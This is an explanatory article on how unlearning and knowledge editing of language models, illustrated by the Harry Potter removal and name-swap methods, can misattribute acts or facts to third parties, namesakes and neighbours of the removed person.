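# Harms to third parties from unlearning and editing AI models

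## How a person is removed from a model, and who else can be harmed

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as a novel or the facts about one person. Developers use it when somebody wants the material removed and training a new model without it would cost too much. The change can harm people who had nothing to do with the request. A model that no longer links a crime to the person who committed it may link the crime to somebody else, and a model that has lost one person's biography may substitute details from another's.

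### How a language model produces a fact

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software either picks the most likely token or picks one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

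The model computes the scores from billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted gradually over a huge body of text. The same weights help produce facts about everyone else, and nothing in the process resembles a file on one person. Researchers often describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "was born in" and a town. In practice, the model tends strongly to give the town a high probability after the person's name and the words "was born in".

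A company can therefore delete someone's entry from its databases and leave the model unchanged. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that the model may have memorised the entry during training, and that the law treats deletion as yes-or-no while removal from a model comes in degrees. They still consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable pieces of data. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) are less sure that the data can be identified, since a fact may derive from records that nobody has located. Both can be right, because a private individual may appear on three web pages, while a person whose trial was in the news appears in reports, comments, summaries and court listings, and a list of documents to forget will probably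 miss some of them.

The sure way to remove material from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that material, but this is usually too expensive. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report in *Who's Harry Potter?* that the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, while they needed about one hour to alter it so that it no longer reproduced the Harry Potter novels.

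### What the terms mean, and who asks for removal

The target is the person, work or fact that a developer wants to remove from a model. The forget set is the material the model should lose, typically passages or questions and answers about the target, and the retain set is material it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the altered model should ideally behave like one trained on the retain set alone.

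Knowledge editing has a narrower aim, which is to change a trained model's answer to one factual question, such as who runs a certain company. Some unlearning methods also supply a new answer. The substitute is whatever these methods put in the target's place, whether a name, a person, an invented fact or a vague category. An output filter, by contrast, blocks certain words before they reach the user and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

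In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) list several reasons for removing information from a model. Users may withdraw consent to the use of their data, the model may reproduce authors' copyrighted work, it may give false or harmful answers, or company policies may have changed since training. Privacy statutes such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also give individuals a right to erasure. Companies face real pressure to comply, though the law is unsettled. Xu and colleagues recount that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, that a court later overturned the decision, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

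None of these grounds involves third parties. A third party here is anyone the altered model may produce statements about, other than the target, the developer and the user. Third parties have not filed a request and usually will not know that one was made.

### The main families of methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest method. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the training text a high probability. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure on the forget set with the sign reversed, so each step makes the target's text less probable. The loss has no upper limit, however. Zhang and colleagues show that the steps do not shrink once the model has lost an answer, so the weights keep moving and the model soon produces gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model altered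 this way answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always", which was a complete success by standard automatic scores.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a floor under the procedure. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the altered model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ after the question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's probability, it minimises the average over the forget set of

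$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. As the answer becomes improbable the expression approaches zero and the push fades. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value receives about 18% of the push that gradient ascent would still apply. Zhang and colleagues could make a model forget half of a set of 200 invented authors in this way, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

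Both procedures specify only what the model should stop producing. A developer can instead pair each question about the target with a substitute answer, or with "I don't know", which makes the model abstain. In both cases, ordinary training raises the probability of the chosen answer. The choice matters a good deal for third parties, because only a substitute answer can contain an accusation against someone else.

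Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared the families on 200 real public figures. They measured how far accuracy fell on the forget set and on unrelated knowledge, and divided the second fall by the first to get a "retain cost". They also ran a general test of fabrication on subjects unconnected with the targets. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights the results were these:

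| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Retain cost | Share of answers free of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Training to refuse | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Substitute passages | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Substitute answers (AltPO) | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

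The substitutes did the most damage, partly because they were written carelessly. One training passage might put Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo, so that the two pulled the weights in opposite directions. When Ye and colleagues wrote a single consistent false biography for each target, accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.49 to 0.38 with hardly any further loss on the retain set. This improves forgetting, but it is worrying for anyone whose life happens to resemble the false biography, because the model now has one coherent story to repeat instead of several that clash.

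The high score for refusal should be treated with caution, because Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had started to refuse questions it should have answered and that the test rewarded this. On a second model, Mistral 7B, refusal training slightly lowered the score. Both models are small, and the table gives error rates but no count of false statements about identifiable people.

A substitute answer does not have to name anyone. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train the model on deliberately vague answers, so that a question about how to contact a certain person gets "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of an e-mail address. They also check each new answer for sensitive content that the old one did not have. A vague answer is harder to write when the only natural answer to a question is a name.

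### Why suppressing one name promotes another

Suppose a court convicted A of fraud, and a developer later removes A from a model. B is a real person who is either connected to A, perhaps as a business partner or as the accountant who reported the fraud, or merely has the name the developer substituted for A's.

Suppose that, before the change, someone asks the model who committed the fraud. Each name is a single token, and the model gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.06, and all other words together 0.04. B's name never appears if the software always picks the most likely word, but B is blamed in about 6 out of 100 answers if the software samples words according to these probabilities.

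Now the developer drives A's probability to zero and does nothing else. The remaining probabilities must still add up to one. If they keep their ratios to each other, each of them grows by the same factor:

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1-p_A}$$

For B this gives 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, and the combined probability of the other words rises from 0.04 to 0.40. B is now blamed in 60 answers out of 100, or in every answer if the software always picks the most likely word, even though the model has learned nothing new about B. The same can happen when A is only partly suppressed. If B and the other words keep the same ratios, B overtakes A as soon as A's probability drops below 0.375.

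The formula comes from *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Its weak point is the assumption that the ratios between the other words' probabilities stay the same. If gradient ascent acted directly on the scores, it would lower A's score and raise every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. The score of B, at 0.06, would rise sixty times as much as that of a word at 0.001, and B's probability would end up above 0.60. Real training changes the shared weights instead, so an actual model could give B a probability above or below 0.60.

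The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Eldan and Russinovich argued against plain gradient ascent because of it. Asked for Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model put nearly all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione", and they reasoned that lowering the probability of "Ron" would make "Hermione" the most likely word. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. In one of their tests, NPO cut the probability of a sentence from 0.98 to 0.06. The sentence said which language an invented author writes in, and the altered model gave the same fact in other words.

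Li's team worried that the secret would survive in a paraphrase. But a person's name often has no paraphrase, so the nearest alternative may well be another person. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the Ron and Hermione case; none of these experiments counted real people to whom a model attributed a target's misdeeds.

Some methods spread the probability more thinly. Zhai and colleagues pull the scores of the leading candidates towards a common value. In one setting they tried, with 1,000 candidates, B would hold about a thousandth of the group's probability. Li and colleagues suppress the model's own most confident alternatives together with the target, which in the fraud example would lower B's probability along with A's. Both teams designed their methods to make forgetting more thorough, so any protection for B is a by-product.

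### Four harms

**The model attributes A's acts to B.** This is misattribution, which can also involve A's works or traits. It can happen by accident, when suppressing A's name makes B's more likely by the arithmetic above. The developer can also cause it directly by training the model to give B's name in place of A's. The people most at risk of accidental misattribution are presumably those mentioned alongside A in the training text, who in a fraud case include victims, witnesses and investigators as well as accomplices. A false statement that someone committed fraud is also a typical basis for a defamation suit.

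**B's facts go to A.** After a model's facts about A are removed, it may still answer when asked who A is, using facts that fit another person, B. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) traces the problem to the triple of subject, relation and object that makes up a fact. Steering a model away from the object leaves the subject and the relation in place, so the model completes the sentence with something plausible but wrong. For instance, Eldan and Russinovich's altered model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director".

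Retraining from scratch would not fully solve this either. In the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model given individuals absent from its training data assigned them false attributes with undue confidence, though with less confidence than it showed for people in the data. A model never trained on text about A might do the same. This would harm the person the removal was meant to help. A asked for an old conviction to disappear, and the model may instead attribute someone else's career or conviction to A. Yao and colleagues conclude that giving no answer is better than giving an incorrect one. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as successful only if the altered model does not fabricate facts about the target.

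**A neighbour's facts are distorted or lost.** A neighbour is a person or fact closely related to the target that should stay unchanged. Let C be A's sister, a surgeon. C's profession has nothing to do with the fraud, but the texts that mention C may also mention A, and some of the same weights probably help to produce facts about both. Removing A could therefore make the model omit C's profession from an answer or get it wrong. An unwanted change to a neighbour's facts is called spillover. Barez and colleagues think the entanglement of facts within a model makes such side effects hard to predict. In a small demonstration on a model with about a billion weights, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning one simple fact disrupted others, and that more distant facts suffered less, at around 8%.

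**A namesake is affected.** A namesake is a real person who has the same name as the target or the substitute. Unless the user adds a town or an occupation, the model receives the same string of characters for everyone who has the name. Training a model to abstain about A can therefore make it abstain about a dentist who is also called A. The demonstration on simple facts gives some reason to expect this, because the effect of unlearning there depended heavily on wording, and a change tied to the spelling of a name would affect everyone who has it. The effect carried over by about half into languages with similar words, and only weakly into Russian and Portuguese.

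Replacing A with an invented person creates the same risk. If a developer attributes A's fraud to the invented person, the developer has accused any real person with that name.

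## Removing Harry Potter from Llama 2

In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, made the seven-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter novels. As far as they knew, nobody had yet published an effective unlearning method for a text-generating model. They released the altered model and asked others to test it, which at least two later teams did. Eldan and Russinovich did not check what the altered model wrote about real people, but one of their sample outputs credits a living novelist with books she never wrote.

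### The word a model without the books would choose

Eldan and Russinovich started from a flaw in gradient ascent. Suppose the books contain a line in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" at that point would mostly damage its handling of the phrase "my name is", which has nothing to do with the novels. The same problem applies to most words in a novel, because a model predicts them from ordinary English. They therefore wanted to replace each token with the one that a model never trained on the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

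For one estimate they did the opposite of unlearning. They trained Llama 2 further on the books and on about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries, and called the result the reinforced model. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt points to the story. If a token's score is higher in the reinforced model than in the original, the token probably belongs to the books, and a formula pushes it down:

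$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each $v$ is the list of scores for all tokens before softmax, and "baseline" means the original model. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that rose with the extra training. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much it lowers them, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "his" scores 7 in the original and 6 in the reinforced one. The generic score for "Ron" is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "his" stays at 7 and becomes the new prediction.

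The formula can leave in place a name it should remove. Suppose the original model ranks Ron first and Hermione second in a passage, and the reinforced model reverses them because it has learned the plot in more detail. The formula lowers Hermione's score because it has risen, which leaves Ron first with less competition than before. Eldan and Russinovich noticed this problem in the novels, where it harms nobody. In the fraud example, further training on reports of the trial would raise A's score and might do little for B's. The formula would then remove A and could leave B as the highest-scoring name. In that case, the next round of training would teach the model to answer B, adding to whatever share of A's lost probability B picks up anyway. This is an extrapolation from the formula, and Eldan and Russinovich did not test such a case.

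Their other estimate used a dictionary. They gave random passages to GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a neutral alternative for each. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch", "Tom" for "Ron" and "Jon" for "Harry". They replaced the terms throughout the text and recorded the original model's predictions at each position of the translated version. For instance, Llama 2 tends to predict "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but something like "art" when the same sentence is about an unknown Jon.

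The combined method replaces $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula with these predictions on the translated text, and the formula then removes any remaining trace of the books. In the final fine-tuning, which needed about 150 steps, the model receives the original text, with Harry and Hogwarts still in it, but has to predict the generic token. In a sample that Eldan and Russinovich print, "Ron" becomes "her", "Harry" becomes "Jack" and "wands" becomes "gaze". They did not want to simply rename Harry inside the model, because every link between the characters would have survived under the new names.

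The replacement names also led the model to write inconsistent text. A line such as "my name is Harry" trained it to answer "my name is Jon", even in a passage that had just called the speaker Harry. Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by training only on a term's first appearance in each block of text. They also found that they needed both estimates. The formula alone failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends, and the dictionary alone could match the combined method's forgetting only with a larger drop in scores on general tests.

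### What the scores could register

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a score they called familiarity. They assembled 300 prompts that hint at the books and had GPT-4 grade the model's completions. Completions with details unique to the novels counted heavily, those that only introduced wizards or similar themes unprompted counted much less, and all others counted as zero. A second version of the score adds up the probability that the model gives to Potter-specific words on 30 prompts. Because GPT-4 graded inaccurately, they also inspected the final completions by hand.

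| Measure | Original model | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 |

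The largest loss on any of the seven general tests was 2.6 percentage points. However, neither these tests nor the familiarity score would reveal a misattribution. If the altered model had replaced Ron with a living politician, the completion would have received a perfect familiarity score of zero, and the general tests do not require the model to give anyone's biography.

The familiarity score also made the method look more effective than it was, according to Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. A model gets a high score only by producing the books' special vocabulary, which the training had replaced. When they asked the released model trivia questions about the books, it did a little better than the original Llama 2 on short answers and only slightly worse on questions with two options. This is a problem for third parties because the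 model apparently still had most of the facts, and had mainly lost the tendency to attach the right names to them in running text.

Lynch and colleagues then tested related subjects, which Eldan and Russinovich had not done, and found that the model had become less familiar with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Real actors and directors made those films, but the test measured only familiarity, so the model may have become vague about them without crediting the wrong people. Of 17 earlier evaluations that Lynch and colleagues reviewed, only one had looked for side effects on similar subjects.

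### Where Dumbledore's probability went

Eldan and Russinovich also printed the most likely next tokens for a few prompts during training. In one prompt, Harry is climbing the headmaster's tower, eager to tell someone his news, and the text stops after "Professor". The original model gives 72% to the token that begins "Dumbledore" and 28% to the one that begins "McGonagall". After 20 steps, the "Dumbledore" token is down to 13%, and "S", which started near zero, leads with 25%. Snape and several other teachers in the books have names beginning with S, so the probability seems to have shifted first to the names of Dumbledore's colleagues. After 120 steps, no token has much more than 15%, and most of those listed are initials and fragments, though the full surname "Smith" appears at nearly 4%.

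Which professor gets the visit hardly matters in a novel. If removing a real offender followed the same course, stopping early would shift part of the blame to the offender's colleagues. Continuing would spread it thinly across people with common surnames such as Smith, which would be better for the colleagues but slightly worse for those people.

### A novelist credited with somebody else's school

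The altered model's description of Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" probably comes partly from the dictionary, because a neutral British name gives a model little information and a profession is a natural thing to say next. The description is harmless for a fictional wizard, but the model could give it to a user asking about a real man with that name. Another prompt is for the major characters of Harry Potter, Snape among them, and the altered model places Snape in "The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air", a real American comedy series.

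The clearest misattribution comes from a prompt asking for famous fictional schools, which does not mention Harry Potter. The original Llama 2's output includes Hogwarts and correctly attributes it to the Harry Potter series. The altered model's output includes a "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributes it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough.

Pinborough is a real English novelist, who wrote the thriller *Behind Her Eyes*, but the "Harry Hex" series does not exist. Hachette UK's page *Sarah Pinborough* lists retellings of fairy tales and a fantasy trilogy that opens with a boy of sixteen, but nothing called "Harry Hex", and none of her books for other publishers has that title either. Her name probably came up because she, like J. K. Rowling, is a British woman who has written fantasy for young readers. Eldan and Russinovich mention the answer only as a leak, because it still contains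 the word "Hogwarts", and do not comment on Pinborough.

The false credit for a school of magic does Pinborough no harm, apart perhaps from suggesting that she copied Rowling, but the same process could easily produce something worse. The model still produced the school, but it attributed it to the wrong real author and added an invented title, which makes the answer sound researched. If unlearning removed the name of the person who committed a fraud at a certain company, the model could name one of the company's other directors or its accountants instead, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes a credit from an accusation.

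The example also suggests that partial removal can harm third parties more than complete removal. If the model had stopped mentioning Hogwarts altogether, it could not have credited Hogwarts to Pinborough.

This is still only one printed answer, and Eldan and Russinovich do not report how often the altered model names Pinborough or any other real author. Small models also misattribute books without any unlearning. The original model answered the same prompt correctly, so the removal is the likely cause, but one sample from each model is not enough to prove it.

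### An audit of the released model

A stronger test would compare the two models on thousands of prompts without deciding beforehand what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the Harry Potter removal in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

Pope's team gave the original and the altered model the same prompts under the same settings and paired their answers. The first set of prompts contained statements about values and personality, and the second contained questions that invite common misconceptions. The third was *BOLD* (2021), a collection of 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. A typical opening is "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". The team grouped the prompts by subject, with 50 groups for *BOLD*.

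For each group, GPT-5 received 20 answers from each model and wrote a short description of how they differed. Pope and colleagues then tested this description as a hypothesis on prompts they had held back. A second language model, Qwen3-Next, received the description and a single answer, without being told which model had produced it, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched the original model. They collected 400 such ratings for each hypothesis about the Harry Potter removal.

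The ratings for one hypothesis yield an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model has a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the altered model, with a tie counting as half. A judge who guesses gets 0.5, and one who always rates the original's answers higher gets 1.

Some useless hypotheses will beat 0.5 by luck. Out of 50, two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold. Pope's team therefore used a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Every hypothesis has a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the description were worthless. The procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $i$ at which

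$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

and accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. With 50 hypotheses, the limit is 0.001 at the first rank and 0.01 at the tenth. This aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses at 5% or less.

None of the 135 hypotheses about values and personality survived, and on average fewer than one of the 15 about misconceptions did. On *BOLD*, an average of 10 out of 50 survived over three runs. According to these hypotheses, the altered model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or gave vague and invented answers. It also assigned people and groups to the wrong roles. One description lists a 1955 German film connected with the actor James Dean as an example of an invented answer. None of the surviving hypotheses mentions Harry Potter.

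The effect is modest. The best hypothesis reached an AUC of 0.644, so the judge would order a random pair of answers correctly about 64% of the time. With 400 ratings, this is about five standard errors above chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A more serious weakness is that the results depend on the choice of judge. With Qwen3-Next, ten hypotheses survived across all three sets of prompts in the comparison run. When Pope's team substituted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only one did, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano only two.

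Ye and colleagues argue that errors might spread so far from the target because repeated training on false answers gives a model a general tendency to produce plausible fabrications, including on unrelated subjects. But their evidence comes from altered models other than the Harry Potter one, and many of the replacements in the Harry Potter training were not false. Replacing "Ron" with "her" only continues the sentence differently, though replacing "Harry" with "Jack" is closer to the false answers they describe.

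### Checking the audit's examples

The hypothesis with the AUC of 0.644 wrongly describes the altered model's use of "cardinal" for DiNardo "instead of archbishop" as an error. Daniel DiNardo was archbishop of Galveston-Houston until 2025 and has been a cardinal since 2007, so either title would have been correct.

The description could pass the blinded test anyway, because the test only measures whether it helps a judge tell the two models apart. The description also mentions unfinished answers, which alone may have been enough. Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis need not be accurate in every clause. The description also lists errors by the original model, which had connected the religious leader George Rapp with the wrong church. The audit therefore gives some evidence that wrong roles became more common, but it doesn't include a count of them checked against an outside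 source.

A second surviving hypothesis, with an AUC of 0.572, concerns musicians. The original model wrote mostly about careers, chart positions and the video game Guitar Hero. The altered model turned to gossip and legal trouble, including a prosecution and a battery case involving named performers, and it produced a threatening quotation absent from the original's answers. This is the closest the audit comes to the fraud example. But Pope and colleagues do not compare the statements with court records or news reports, and some musicians have faced charges. The description is evidence that the altered model changed the subject to crime more often. Determining whether it accused anyone falsely would require checking each case, and repeating the names before then could spread a false accusation.

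Pope and colleagues found a much stronger effect from knowledge editing. Ten edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights led it to recast entertainers as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims, often with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. The clearest such hypothesis reached an AUC of 0.877. One edit had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question about where an eighteenth-century theatre director died, which suggests that the new fact affected the model's biographies of unrelated people.

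### From a wizard to a real person

Harry Potter is a convenient target because the books' vocabulary is so distinctive that a grader can usually recognise a leak, and because researchers can print false statements about a wizard without hurting anyone. The experiment shows that a removal aimed only at fiction can still produce a false statement about a real person.

The Harry Potter case gives little evidence of how often a model would name other people in place of a real target, and it may well understate the danger. A real person's relatives and colleagues can be harmed when the model names them instead, whereas Harry's friends are fictional. The neutral replacement names are also riskier outside fiction, because a "Jon" in a report about a particular company may match one of its employees. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would carry over easily to non-fiction, which has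 fewer unique terms. They also acknowledged that GPT-4's knowledge of the novels had helped with the dictionary. GPT-4 will have no such knowledge of most private individuals.

On the other hand, removing a little-known person might take a much lighter change, with fewer side effects. The Harry Potter novels, and everything people have written about them, are all over the training data, so the removal had to overcome unusually many associations. An experiment on Harry Potter cannot settle which consideration matters more. The later version by Liu and colleagues is a more direct test because it swaps the names of real people.

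## Forgetting 100 real people by using other people's names

Liu and colleagues adapted the Harry Potter method to make a model forget a real person but keep everything else in the documents about that person. One of their targets is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819 in Rantzau, in Holstein. After a successful removal, the model can no longer answer where Wattenbach came from, but it can still answer where Rantzau is. For third parties, this is a better aim than erasing whole documents, because a page about one person usually also contains facts about their family and colleagues. However, the method uses other people's names, and in some of the team's trials an altered model answered a question about one person with facts about another. All the errors come from models deliberately altered in experiments, not from commercial chatbots.

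### Swapping the name and swapping it back

The training text is the target's Wikipedia page. For every position on the page, Liu's team computes a prediction that the altered model will learn to imitate:

1. Software replaces the target's name with a substitute's, so that "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" becomes, for example, "Paul Marston was born in".
2. The original model predicts the next token of the changed text. An added instruction tells it to complete a passage about Paul Marston, because other details on the page may still point to Wattenbach.
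3. Wherever the page mentions the target, the software moves any probability that the model gave to the substitute's name back to the target's name.

The altered model then trains on the unchanged page until its predictions are close to these. It learns to continue "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" with whatever the original model would have predicted for Marston.

Eldan and Russinovich's method had no third step, and their altered model could change a character's name in the middle of a passage. Swapping the name back fixes this, but it removes only the substitute's name, so the altered model presents the substitute's facts as the target's. If the substitute were a real person about whom the model had a good deal of information, the model would be trained to give that person's birthplace and career as the target's without ever mentioning the substitute.

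### Averaging over twenty names

Liu's team justifies the swap with a causal argument. Call the text so far $X$, the next token $Y$ and the facts about the target $E$. The facts influence both $X$ and $Y$, because somebody who knows Wattenbach's life draws on it for the first half of a sentence as well as the second. The team wants the prediction that follows from the text alone, and a standard formula in causal inference, the backdoor adjustment, gives it:

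$$p(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_{e} p(Y\mid X=x,\,E=e)\;p(E=e)$$

Here $do(X=x)$ means that somebody sets the text to $x$, so the choice of words carries no information about the target's life. The sum covers every set of facts $e$ that the target might have had, each weighted by its probability. In the actual world $e$ is "1819, Rantzau", and in an imagined one it might be "1923, New York".

The original model has learned only the actual facts, so the imagined ones have to come from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues assume that the target could have had the facts of any real person, with the same probability for each. A name swap then supplies one imagined life, and an average over $N$ names approximates the sum:

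$$\hat p(Y\mid do(X=x))=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(Y\mid X=x,\,E=e_i)$$

where $e_i$ stands for whatever the model associates with the $i$-th name. The team used 20 names. The Harry Potter method corresponds roughly to using one.

The assumption is better understood as a way to express complete ignorance than as a description of Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century historian who could hardly have had the life of a living pop singer. A more worrying assumption in the derivation, for third parties, is that facts about everyone else stay fixed. This is true by definition in the formula, but facts about different people share weights in a real model, so only an experiment can show whether it holds there.

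A small example with invented numbers shows what the averaging does. Suppose a developer uses three substitute names to remove A, and the original model would answer a question about each one's birthplace with these probabilities:

| Answer | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Madrid | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Leeds | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
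| "I don't know" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With any one of these names, the altered model would learn to name a city. With all three, its most likely answer would be "I don't know", because each name leads to a different city but all three give the same probability of abstaining. With 20 names and 20 cities in the same pattern, each city's average probability would be only 0.035.

But the false answers still add up to 0.70 in every column. If the software samples answers at random instead of picking the most likely one, it will name a city about 70% of the time. The effect also depends on different names leading to different answers. If Hamburg were as likely with Name 2 as with Name 1, it would average 0.42 and the model would state it as a fact. At least six of the team's 20 names sound German, among them Siegfried Drescher and Rudolf Engel, so some names are likely to lead to the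 same answer on questions about nationality or language.

It is a little surprising that training on encyclopedia pages produces abstention, because such pages hardly ever continue with "I don't know". Liu and colleagues investigated this with 30 runs for each number of names, covering five pairs of targets and six sets of names. When they answered questions directly from the averaged predictions, abstention became more common as they added names. The altered models showed the same pattern, although they had trained only on the pages.

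### The test on 100 people

Liu and colleagues took their 100 targets from Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, and left out anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month. They had GPT-4 write up to 20 questions about each person and kept those that the original model, the same version of Llama 2 as in the Harry Potter experiment, could answer. They kept only people with at least four such questions, which left 476 questions whose answers the model was meant to forget. The altered model should still correctly answer another 1,826 questions about people, places and other entities linked from the targets' pages, and 493 about the 100 people with the most-viewed pages. The team removed 2, 20 or all 100 people at once.

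The linked entities are an improvement on the Harry Potter tests because they include the neighbours whom a removal is most likely to affect. But the questions to forget have a serious gap, because the team told GPT-4 to put the target's full name in every one. A question can therefore be about the position Wattenbach held at Berlin, but not about which historian held it. In the fraud example, the test would include "What crime did A commit?" and leave out "Who committed the fraud?" It can show that a model attributes B's facts to A, but can hardly show that it attributes A's crime to B.

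The method has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their causal argument fails for text such as "Germany is the birth country of", where the person's name is the answer. They expect few such sentences on Wikipedia pages, most of which begin with the subject's name, and propose rewriting other documents in Wikipedia's style. News reports about a trial probably contain many more sentences of this kind.

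The test also includes only facts that the model had learned, but a person requesting removal cannot see which facts those are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied this problem with gradient ascent on a model that had memorised facts about invented authors. When the request covered only memorised facts, the average probability of correct answers about other invented authors fell from 0.995 to 0.66 after 60 steps. When the request also included an equal number of facts absent from the model's training, the probability fell to 0.41. The added facts had less effect on the answers the model generated, whose overlap with the correct wording was 0.64 without them and 0.61 with them. Still, if A's request includes facts the model never learned, it can apparently weaken the model's recall of facts about people who made no request. Kim's team did not test this with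 name swaps.

### How often the altered models abstained

Two language models, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, graded the answers about the targets. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the first three columns are GPT-4's:

| Method | Privacy | Quality of answer | Abstention | Abstention (Llama as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
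| Instruction not to answer | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Training on abstaining answers | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Harry Potter method | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Improved swap, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Improved swap, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The averaged method abstained on 84% of the questions, against 49% for the Harry Potter method. That comparison is a little unfair to Eldan and Russinovich, because Liu's team had to reimplement their method without the original code and left out the reinforced model. Most of the gain seems to come from the instruction to use the substitute's facts and from swapping the names back, since the improved swap with a single name already reached 0.82. Averaging made a larger difference in the trials with only two targets.

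The abstention score also has problems. Gradient ascent got 0.69 for abstention and 0.01 for quality, so GPT-4 evidently counted a lot of gibberish as an admission of ignorance. The grading instruction also accepts answers that call the target a fictional character or deny that the target exists, and both claims are false for a historian with a Wikipedia page. The sample answer from the averaged method is better because it says that no information could be found and that the name may be misspelled.

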